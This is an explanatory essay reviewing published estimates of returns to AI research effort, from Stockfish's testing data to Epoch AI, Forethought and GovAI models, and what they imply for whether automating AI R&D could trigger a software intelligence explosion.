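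Research inputs and outputs are also hard to measure. Bloom and his co-workers estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, but college graduates in 1949 differed from those in 2015. Economists have to infer total factor productivity from a model, and the results depend on the model. One estimate of total factor productivity growth in China between 1978 and 2004 is 3.6 per cent a year, while another is close to zero.

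### Stockfish

Stockfish provides far better data than a national economy does. Its developers measure how many Elo points each new version gains and test every proposed change on Fishtest, a network of computers that plays the changed program against the old one. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of the engine's strength from 2013 onwards and measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day.

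They first had to convert Elo points into efficiency. On the advice of a major contributor to the project, they counted a gain of E points as multiplying efficiency by e^(E/143). By this measure, a program that gains 99 points is as strong as the old version on a computer twice as fast.

The conversion matters because chess has also been used to argue against an intelligence explosion. In a blog post, Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, argued that if designing machines is like chess, each increase in intelligence will add less and less to the ability to make the next one. In its example, intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so it grows only slightly faster than linearly. The post is about how intelligent one machine can become. In the scenario where r matters, a program that needs half the computation can run as two copies on the same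 hardware, however many Elo points that is worth, and λ already accounts for how much the second copy adds.

Unlike American productivity, the pace of testing at Fishtest rose and fell while Stockfish kept improving, so the two effects could be separated:

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β (how much harder progress becomes) | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ (value of more tests at the same time) | 0.392 | 0.079 |
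| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The estimate of r is a little more than one standard error below 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value has roughly a one in eight chance of being above 1. Epoch AI called this weak evidence against a self-feeding acceleration, on the assumption that AI research resembles work on chess programs.

Dividing the growth rates gives a very different estimate of r. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, which makes r about 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value of 0.825. This shortcut works only when output and effort have both settled into steady growth, and the fitted values imply that Stockfish had not reached that point. If the number of tests kept growing by 23 per cent a year, Stockfish's efficiency growth should eventually slow from 55 per cent a year to about 19 per cent (0.825 × 23).

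The result also depends on the conversion from Elo. If doubling the computer's speed were worth 82 points instead of 99, r would be exactly 1, and at the older rule of thumb of 60 points it would be about 1.4. Some independent evidence supports 99. Growth of 55 per cent a year multiplies efficiency by 33 over eight years, which is close to the 32-fold difference in computing power that hippke found between the 2013 and 2021 versions.

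In 2020 the developers gave Stockfish a small neural network for judging positions, and its efficiency jumped. Ordinary statistical models assume many small random changes and fit such a jump badly, so Erdil and his co-workers used one that allows for occasional large gains. They fitted it to the first 80 per cent of the record and tested it on the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under a version in which the number of tests affects progress as under one in which it does not. The researchers chose the 80 per cent split so that the jump fell in the part used for fitting. Otherwise, the comparison would mostly have reflected which version happened to give the jump a higher probability.

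Erdil and his co-workers regarded a factor of 16 as weaker evidence than they would have liked. They also could not rule out that some of the apparent effect of testing on progress was due to people running more tests when a program looked promising, as it might with a new method such as the neural network. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding a variable that changes effort without affecting progress in any other way. The team looked for one but found none that was convincing.

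The study also uses a narrower measure of input than Yudkowsky proposed. He wanted to measure engineers' time and computing resources, whereas the study counts Fishtest tests. Each test needs a developer's idea and computer time to try it, so the count combines the two and can't show whether Stockfish would have improved faster with more programmers or with more computers.

### Four fields with one observation each

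Most software has no record as detailed as Stockfish's. Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement for each of four other fields. They measured effort by the number of people who had published in each field, according to OpenAlex, a database of research papers. In the table, "sample efficiency" means how few attempts a program needs to learn a task by reinforcement learning.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90 per cent range |
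|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (sample efficiency) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

One average can't determine four unknown quantities (β, λ, θ and the amount of random variation), so the researchers began with a very wide range of guesses and used Bayes' rule to narrow it, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in his third step. Before seeing any data, they gave r a 90 per cent chance of being between 0.03 and 37.5. The single observation narrowed this range considerably.

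All four medians are above 1, which Epoch AI took to mean that returns above 1 are very plausible for software. It still gave more weight to Stockfish, where the data are much better.

The narrower ranges are less informative than they appear. The researchers set their initial guesses so that efficiency and effort would typically both grow exponentially, in which case dividing the growth rates gives the right answer. Their median for computer vision is 1.44, and simple division gives 1.45. For Stockfish, however, division gave an r three times too high. The same error in computer vision would mean that r is really about 0.5, and a single observation is not enough to detect it.

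The rates of improvement are also uncertain. The range for r in computer vision assumes that efficiency doubled every nine months, but the study of image classifiers behind that figure had an interval of 4 to 25 months. Simple division with the nine-month figure gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, as OpenAI had estimated, r would be 0.8. A doubling time of 25 months would give 0.5, and one of 4 months would give 3.3.

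Satisfiability solvers have the highest r and the only range entirely above 1, but the evidence for their doubling time is the weakest. The researchers derived it by combining the usual two years for Moore's law with a statement, in the summary of a 2020 study, that algorithms had contributed at least as much progress as hardware. Grace found that running times fell by 19 per cent a year, which means that speed doubled every 3.3 years. Using that rate would reduce the simple estimate of r for solvers from 4.2 to 2.5, and using the 10 per cent a year in her conclusion would reduce it to about 1.3.

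Estimates based on author counts also depend on where one draws the boundary of the field. Suppose a program's efficiency doubles five times while the number of specialists who work on it increases from 10 to 320 and the wider field grows from 10,000 to 20,000 people. The number of specialists also doubles five times, which gives an r of about 1, but the wider field doubles only once, which gives an r of about 5. An author count for linear programming may include someone who published a paper applying it to a delivery schedule but never worked on a solver. Erdil and his co-workers accepted that the results change with the measure of effort and that they had too little data to choose between measures.

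The derivation of the threshold also requires A to measure how much research a fixed set of computers can do, so the relevant efficiency is that of running programs. The figures for Stockfish, solvers and linear programming measure running time, but those for computer vision measure the computation needed to train a network, and those for reinforcement learning measure the number of attempts. A laboratory that halves the computation it needs for training can't necessarily run twice as many copies of its existing model. Epoch AI acknowledged that an r of 1 therefore has no exact significance for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

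None of the four estimates includes the computation that researchers used for experiments, although computers improved greatly in these years. Any progress that came from better machines is therefore credited to the researchers, which makes r too high. Epoch AI thought the similar pace of hardware and software progress might mean that software needs better hardware to keep improving, as Hanson had suggested in 2013, so it did not regard its results as strong evidence that software could accelerate by itself. Omitting this computation is a more serious problem for AI laboratories, where experiments are very expensive.

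### More minds or faster minds

Yudkowsky thought that adding scientists did surprisingly little for science, and wrote that an extra decade seemed much more valuable than "adding warm bodies". Jones's equation quantifies this comparison. With Stockfish's λ of 0.39, doubling the number of tests raises the pace of progress by 31 per cent. Ten times as many tests raise it about 2.5-fold, so one year of testing at that rate would achieve about as much as two and a half years at the usual rate. A thousandfold increase in testing would raise the pace of progress about 15-fold.

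The two exponents also separate two of Yudkowsky's explanations for why extra scientists add so little. If problems become harder as a field matures, the effect appears in β, and AI researchers would face the same difficulty. Losses from duplicated work, careerism or funding committees appear in λ, and AIs that organise themselves better might avoid some of them.

Stockfish shows both effects. Each doubling of efficiency makes further progress about 28 per cent slower for the same number of tests, and extra tests run at the same time have sharply diminishing value. An open-source project with automatic testing has few of the institutions that Yudkowsky blamed, so its low λ counts somewhat against his explanation. This evidence is indirect, though, because λ here measures the effect of additional tests, not additional people.

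Other estimates of λ do little to settle the matter. The American data can't separate λ from β. In the four fields with one observation, the median λ is between 1.3 and 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. But the ranges are very wide (0.3 to 6.0 for computer vision). Erdil and colleagues also cite a 2020 survey of economic studies, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort.

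Yudkowsky ranked the speed of minds above their number, and the Stockfish estimates show how much this could matter. If everything in a project, including its test computers, ran twice as fast, progress would be twice as fast in calendar time whatever the value of λ. If software gains went entirely into speed, so that research ran A times as fast with the same number of workers, the growth rate would be proportional to A^(1 − β) and would rise as A grew whenever β was below 1.

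Stockfish's β is 0.476. At that value, each doubling of efficiency would multiply the growth rate by 1.44 if the gain went into speed, implying an explosion, and by 0.94 if it went into more copies running in parallel, implying a gradual slowdown. A real project would probably fall between the two, since better software can make a program think faster only up to a point, and the computers that run its tests would not speed up with it.

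## Returns to research effort inside AI laboratories

Estimates of r that omit the computation used in experiments are least reliable for AI companies, where experiments cost more than the salaries of the people who run them. According to one press report, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research computation in 2024 and $700 million on salaries. Whether r is above 1 for AI research therefore depends on how much of the progress to credit to researchers rather than computation.

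### A first range for r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen once AI systems could do every task in AI research, if the stock of computers stayed the same. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published the report. Eth and Davidson started from Epoch AI's values of r for five kinds of software, which run from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for satisfiability solvers. They considered computer vision, at 1.4, the most relevant to modern AI.

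They also made a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. In Sherry and Thompson's survey of textbook algorithms, the median family improved by 28 per cent a year on very large problems. American programming jobs grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or very roughly 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. They advised readers to treat this figure with great caution because its assumptions are questionable.

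Eth and Davidson then made three adjustments. The figures for AI measure how efficiently a model trains, but laboratories also improve models after training and find ways to run them faster. These gains multiply those from better training, and Eth and Davidson thought counting them might raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities, which measures of efficiency largely miss, might raise it by another factor of two. This gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4. But all the historical progress happened while computers were improving, so they reduced the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of hardware.

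None of the three adjustments comes from a measurement. The final range is centred on the threshold of 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it does not establish whether the true value is above or below 1.

Even an r below 1 could bring fast progress for a while. Eth and Davidson imagined that software was doubling in efficiency every month when AI took over the research. With an r of 0.7, each doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the last, and software would become about 30 times as efficient within a year. With an r of 3, each doubling would take 63 per cent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months. They expected r to fall eventually, as software approached the limits of what a given computer can do, but saw no reason to think those limits lie just above human ability.

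Eth and Davidson also considered the time it takes to train a model. If every new generation needs a training run of several months, the run slows the cycle however large the gain from each step, much as delayed neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile. They argued that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Training time would then delay an explosion without preventing it, provided that shorter runs keep producing better models, which nobody has tested over many generations.

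### Dividing the credit between people and machines

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill examined the data behind such estimates in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They first repeated the earlier method, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. The result for computer vision was 1.26, with a 90 per cent range of 0.73 to 2.09. For language models it was 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. This was the only one of their three ranges that lay entirely above 1.

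They didn't trust these figures much. Counting papers on language misses work done elsewhere, such as the residual connections that transformers borrowed from computer vision. It also misses much of what happens inside companies, where researchers train models and publish little. So they made a second estimate from OpenAI's own growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

| Quantity | Continuous growth rate a year | Growth factor a year |
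|---|---|---|
| Spending on computation | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Efficiency of training software | 1.1 | 3.0 |

If staff are the only input, dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3, and software could accelerate itself. But computation grew faster than staff. Ho and Whitfill gave computation a weight of 0.67 because they estimated that laboratories spend 59 to 75 per cent of their research money on it, and in a competitive market an input's share of spending should equal its contribution to output. The combined input then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year, and r falls to 0.96.

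That correction concerns the past. A further one applies to the future, because in a software intelligence explosion only the number of automated researchers grows and the computers stay the same. Ho and Whitfill illustrated this with a standard formula in economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

research input = (computation)^(2/3) × (labour)^(1/3).

Under this formula, doubling the number of researchers without adding computers raises research input by only 26 per cent, so r has to be divided by three before it is compared with the threshold of 1. This lowers the laboratory estimate from 0.96 to 0.32, the language-model estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 and the vision estimate from 1.26 to 0.42, all well below the threshold.

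The result depends heavily on the inputs. In an online discussion of the same question, one participant assumed that computation had grown fourfold a year, labour 1.6-fold and software efficiency 3.5-fold, and gave computation a weight of 0.4. This puts r at 1.5, and 60 per cent of that is 0.9. Assuming that each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of research labour raises the result to 1.8. Participants had guessed at most of these numbers, and small changes to them can move the result from a fizzle to an explosion.

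Ho and Whitfill acknowledged that their laboratory estimate also leaves out research done elsewhere. OpenAI uses ideas from universities, where staff numbers and computing power probably grew more slowly. Counting that work would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

### Can researchers replace computation?

The Cobb–Douglas formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 1. With this elasticity, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money would double its computation per researcher if wages doubled relative to the price of computation. With an elasticity of 2, it would quadruple its computation per researcher. With an elasticity of zero, it would change nothing, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computation.

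If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is above 1, unlimited labour can produce unlimited research on a fixed stock of computers. If it is below 1, research input approaches a ceiling set by the computers, however many researchers there are. Software could then accelerate its own progress only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced, which would have produced accelerating progress even with a constant number of human researchers.

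Epoch AI had objected in general terms that an acceleration could last only until research ran short of computation. Tom Davidson quotes and takes up this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Epoch AI admitted that no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution existed for AI research, and relied on evidence from other parts of the economy, including a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval of how easily labour replaces capital in American manufacturing.

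Factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, because researchers can find training methods that reduce the computation their next experiments need, while assembly-line workers can't make their machines cheaper by thinking harder. Eth and Davidson gave the example of a new algorithm that let researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. Every researcher with a laptop could then run experiments on that scale. Eth and Davidson also expected a huge automated workforce to learn more from each experiment. It could find bugs before a run starts, stop a run once the answer is clear, and choose small experiments whose results carry over to large models. OpenAI had predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. If experiments still needed too much computation, researchers could turn to work that requires few experiments, such as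 prompting and the software around a model.

One commenter questioned how far such a formula can be extrapolated by imagining AI companies with their present staff but only a man with an abacus to do the arithmetic. An economist there who measured an elasticity below 1 might conclude that modern chips would speed up AI research only about fourfold. That conclusion is absurd, and a ceiling on the value of extra labour could be wrong for the same reason. The commenter estimated that computation for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, far more than any factory study covers. But this shows only that the formula can fail when extrapolated far, not that the ceiling is too high to matter in the first year of an intelligence explosion.

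### Four laboratories, opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced the factory data with data from AI companies. They covered OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, which gives at most 25 pairs of company and year.

Their method estimates the elasticity from how far companies shift towards computation when it gets cheaper relative to staff. Staff numbers came from a commercial database, wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and the price of computation from the rental cost of the chips each company was probably using. For the computation each company used for research, the researchers estimated the computation used to train its published models and applied a single reported ratio, from OpenAI in 2024, to every company and year.

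| What counts as the second input besides staff | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All computation spent on research | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Number of experiments at the scale of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Chips became cheaper, and the companies bought so much more computation that it looks like a good substitute for people. But the largest models grew much faster than chips improved, so an experiment at their scale became more expensive. The companies did not replace such experiments with staff, so people and large experiments appear to be needed in fixed proportions. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate of −0.10 is within a standard error of zero.

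If the first figure is right, computation doesn't stand in the way and an r above 1 is enough for an intelligence explosion, but if the second is right, no number of researchers can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the second. Under the first version's assumptions, the size of the largest models should have no separate effect on how companies divide their budgets, but including it changed the result.

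Whitfill and Wu drew only tentative conclusions, and the data justify their caution. The staff numbers include people in sales and operations, and allowing for guesswork in the data roughly doubles both standard errors. The most serious problem is that they use a single ratio of research to training computation, so the number of large experiments a company can run hardly changes over the years by construction. They warned that this could make the second estimate, which matters most for the objection, badly wrong.

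Reducing the compute each experiment needs could avoid the bottleneck even if the elasticity is low. If doubling software efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips, neither input limits the other, and the condition for an explosion is again an r above 1. Whitfill and Wu accepted this argument for the first version of their model, provided that the same improvements help experiments and researchers equally.

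Better software does not reduce the compute each experiment needs if useful experiments must be a fixed fraction of the size of the best model and the software gains go into making that model more capable. Each experiment then has to grow along with the model. A laboratory might avoid this by holding its largest model at a fixed level of capability for a time while it improved efficiency.

The same argument applies to the past. If better software will let the same chips run more experiments, it also did so between 2022 and 2025, so research input grew faster than spending on chips suggests. With Ho and Whitfill's numbers, effective computation for experiments grew at 1.3 + 1.1, or 2.4 a year, and total research input at about 1.9, which lowers r from 0.96 to 0.58. Because both inputs now grow with software, r needs no further reduction for the fixed stock of chips and can be compared directly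 with the threshold. The new value is higher than 0.32 but still below the threshold, so progress would still fizzle out.

### A thousand times the computing power

Yudkowsky asked how the value of smarter researchers compares with that of a thousand times as much computing power, and had not expected strong data on the question. The elasticity allows a partial answer. For a laboratory that initially spends two thirds of its research budget on computation, the table shows how much research input grows if the number of either researchers or computers is multiplied by a thousand. A factor of 10 means the same gain as having ten times as many researchers and ten times as many computers.

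| Elasticity of substitution | A thousand times the researchers | A thousand times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, all research computation) | 174 | 522 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu, large experiments) | 1 | 1 |

At every positive elasticity in the table, increasing computation helps more than increasing the number of researchers by the same factor, because computation starts with the larger share of the budget. At an elasticity of 1, matching a thousandfold increase in computation would take a million times as many researchers. At 2.58, it would take about three thousand times as many. At zero, increasing either one doesn't help unless the other also increases.

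These figures understate the value of computation to an AI project, since a laboratory could also use it to train larger models. Yudkowsky asked about smarter researchers, but all these studies count researchers without measuring their ability, so they answer only part of his question. A researcher who picks the right experiment the first time saves the computation that failed experiments would have used. Greater ability might therefore substitute for computation much better than additional researchers do, though no published data set shows how much better.

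### Two kinds of progress

Karthik Tadepalli, of the AI policy institute GovAI, objected to treating researchers as interchangeable. If research labour is measured in a single unit, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) avoids this implication for research as a whole, but still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task.

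In his model, AI research consists of many tasks, and progress requires all of them. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61 in his main calculation, so extra output on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and AI systems that supply as much work as 1,000 more. Its research capacity can't exceed 1,100, even if AI learns to do nearly every task, because learning new tasks only spreads the same amount of AI work over more of them. Suppose instead that AI can do half the tasks and supplies unlimited work on them. People still have to do the other half, and with Tadepalli's elasticity the laboratory's capacity can't exceed that of about 590 researchers. If AI could do 90 per cent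 of the tasks, this limit would rise to about 37,000.

Research capacity can't exceed the lower of these two limits. Better efficiency raises the supply of AI labour, and better capability raises the limit set by the tasks that need people. Efficiency and capability each have their own return, which is the number of times the corresponding limit doubles when cumulative research doubles. If efficiency returns are below 1, the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If capability returns are below 1, the remaining human tasks hold progress back. An explosion on fixed hardware needs both returns to be above 1.

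Tadepalli's figure for efficiency, 1.07, is the growth rate of software efficiency (0.92 a year) divided by that of laboratory staff (0.86). He gave half the weight in the 0.92 to the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper chips. This measures efficiency in running a model, which is what the threshold concerns, whereas most earlier estimates for AI used the cost of training. He gave the other half to three estimates from training, including the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that does not depend on scale.

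Tadepalli measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50 per cent success. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He then estimated how research work divides between short and long tasks, and concluded that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still done by people. Together these estimates give capability returns of 3.45.

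| | Main estimate | Median of simulations | 95 per cent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 per cent |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 per cent |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49 per cent |

The simulations draw each of six inputs at random from its plausible range. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability return was in 37 per cent, and only the efficiency return was in 7 per cent. Tadepalli stressed that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing the other five inputs would remove 24 per cent.

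The efficiency figure could easily fall on either side of the threshold. Dropping Gundlach and colleagues' scale-independent estimate, which at 0.09 a year is a tenth of the others, would raise efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. Counting computation for experiments as part of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill did, would lower them to 0.8. Tadepalli used that larger measure of effort only as the top of his range, and his model otherwise leaves out computation for experiments. He described the model as a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion, leaving the computation bottleneck for others to study.

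The capability figure has a weaker foundation, although it looks safer. Tadepalli based the division of work between short and long tasks on 96 METR tasks. Only 15 of these took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If he had fitted his curve to tasks longer than one hour, the main estimate would have been about 1.4. METR chose these tasks to test AI systems, and nobody has shown that they resemble the work of an AI laboratory.

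His model also leaves out the wider benefits of AI systems that choose research directions better than any person. It counts them only as more efficient at that one task, although a good choice of direction may improve all the research that follows. This is a large omission for Yudkowsky's purposes, because he ranked the quality of minds above their speed, size and number.

### The published estimates together

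Tadepalli also listed a figure of 1.2 by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who started from computer vision, and the table includes it with the others. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are 90 per cent intervals, some 95 per cent, and Eth and Davidson's are judgements.

| Estimate | Output | Research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish's efficiency | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
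| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | Mainly numbers of researchers | – | 1 to 4 |
| The same, fixed hardware | AI software in general | Adjusted by judgement | – | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Not stated in Tadepalli's list | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Published papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
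| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and computation | 0.96 | None given |
| The same, fixed hardware | Language models | OpenAI's staff and computation | 0.32 | None given |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | Mainly the cost of running models | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Tadepalli, capability | Limit set by human-only tasks | Laboratory staff | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Estimates that count only people or papers are mostly above 1, while those that also count computation are below 1. The disagreement is therefore more about what researchers needed to improve software than about how fast it has improved.

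Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reviewed this evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group of 22 includes Eth, Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The group concluded that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but that the evidence on computation is mixed. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they must, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion.

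They illustrated what the higher estimates of r imply. Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, the exponents in Jones's equation are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about nine doublings, which would take 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

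This calculation ignores any shortage of computation. With the Cobb–Douglas formula and a fixed stock of computers, the effective value of λ falls to a third. Each doubling would then take about 46 per cent longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take more than 23 years.

Chan and colleagues also listed reasons why the true r could differ from the estimates, several of which push it down:

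- Existing estimates come from years when computation grew quickly, so they may credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, as Epoch AI has also argued.
- Economists have tested the equation on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year. An explosion would be far outside that experience. Taken literally, the equation turns infinite labour into infinite progress at once, although some problems have to be solved in order.
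- Nobody knows how to convert a gain in training efficiency into a number of extra researchers. It is also unclear whether the returns to research on running models are the same as on training them.

Other considerations suggest higher returns. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Researchers might also learn to get more from small experiments. Errors in counting researchers can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on how fast neighbouring fields grew.

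### Experiments

Ho and Whitfill thought that further statistical work on existing data would add little, and proposed experiments instead. One would randomly assign different amounts of computation to research teams with the same goal, and measure how much each team improved an algorithm. This would directly measure what researchers lose when computers are scarce, rather than inferring it from what companies bought. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can find improvements with little computation, and a shortage of it matters less. They also wanted to separate gains from better data and gains from better algorithms under controlled conditions, because an intelligence explosion could be less likely if most progress came from data.

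Others have since run parts of this programme. Patel and Han separated the gains due to better text from those due to better model designs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which is evidence against treating small experiments as a reliable guide, though their own tests were small. Nobody seems to have published a trial that assigns computation budgets at random. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that more data was still needed to settle how much experiments limit progress, and Tadepalli found no estimate of how well AI labour replaces human researchers across research tasks.

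Some readers doubted that such experiments would help. One thought it better to study the tasks that AI would have to take over and what stops it from doing them, such as its need for many examples. Ho and Whitfill acknowledged that testing whether a method works at the largest scale takes a training run at that scale, which only a few companies can afford. These companies also have records that would improve the estimates without any experiment. Chan and colleagues recommended that governments consider requiring them to report how they divide their research spending between people, computation for experiments and computation for running AI researchers.

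## Models that combine the growth curves

Yudkowsky expected hardware, algorithms and minds to reinforce one another. He wanted one model that combined their growth curves, with each rival position represented by a choice of parameters. Several researchers have since combined some of the curves, mostly by adapting growth economics.

These models all build on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, the economist behind the idea production function. The paper divides production into many tasks, some of which machines can do. Tadepalli later applied the same model to AI research. Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even if machines do unlimited work on their share, output can rise by a factor of at most (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ)). According to Tadepalli, Davidson and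 later modellers put σ between 0.5 and 0.67, so automating 20 per cent of the tasks can raise output by a factor of at most 1.6 to 2, and automating 90 per cent by at most 100 to about 1,000. The tasks left to people therefore limit growth until very few of them remain.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Tom Davidson applied this idea to AI in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Its premise is that AI capabilities increase continuously with training compute and better algorithms. His model includes spending on computation, research on chips and research on algorithms. If a laboratory doubles its spending while chips and algorithms each become twice as good, its effective compute grows eightfold.

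In the model, chips and algorithms each have a curve of returns to research. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy and in research itself. The extra research improves chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks. Because AI takes over the work gradually, the model covers the years before full automation, which many later models leave out.

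In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander summarises Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Alexander had earlier called this kind of forecast a slow takeoff, but came to agree with Davidson that the name was wrong, since progress can be continuous and still very fast.

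The length of the transition depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do the last jobs than the first 20 per cent, and on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose it needs 10,000 times more. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years, and if automated research raises the growth to a hundredfold a year, it takes two. If AI needs only ten times more, the transition takes one year at the slower rate and six months at the faster one.

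This lets the model represent part of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Someone who expects general ability to arrive abruptly can choose a small gap, and someone who expects gradual progress can choose a large one. But the history of chips and algorithms can't show which is right, because no AI had automated a fifth of the economy when Davidson wrote.

Epoch AI coded the model and ran its simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can enter their own parameters. A later reader on the forum where Davidson posted called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

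### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, studied a narrower case in more detail. They assumed that AI has fully automated AI research and that the stock of computers stays fixed. As an example, they imagined a company replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally able but think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

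In their model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Here r is the returns to research after an allowance for the fixed supply of computation for experiments. The other exponent, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles. The simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
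|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r, when AI takes over | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Improvement left before software reaches its limits | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The range for the initial speed-up comes largely from opinion. Surveys of researchers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. A simple formula gave about 15 times, the product of a 2.8-fold gain from having 30 times as many researchers and a 5.5-fold gain from thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, since weaker AI systems might already have found the easy improvements.

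They assumed that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. At the median, r has fallen from 1.2 to 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits, an improvement of about 70-fold. Progress speeds up until then and slows afterwards.

To estimate the limits, they compared AI training with human learning. They estimated that a brain does 10^24 operations in 30 years, and assumed that the AI that takes over research would need 10^28 to train. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement, or between 10^2 and 10^6 given the uncertainty.

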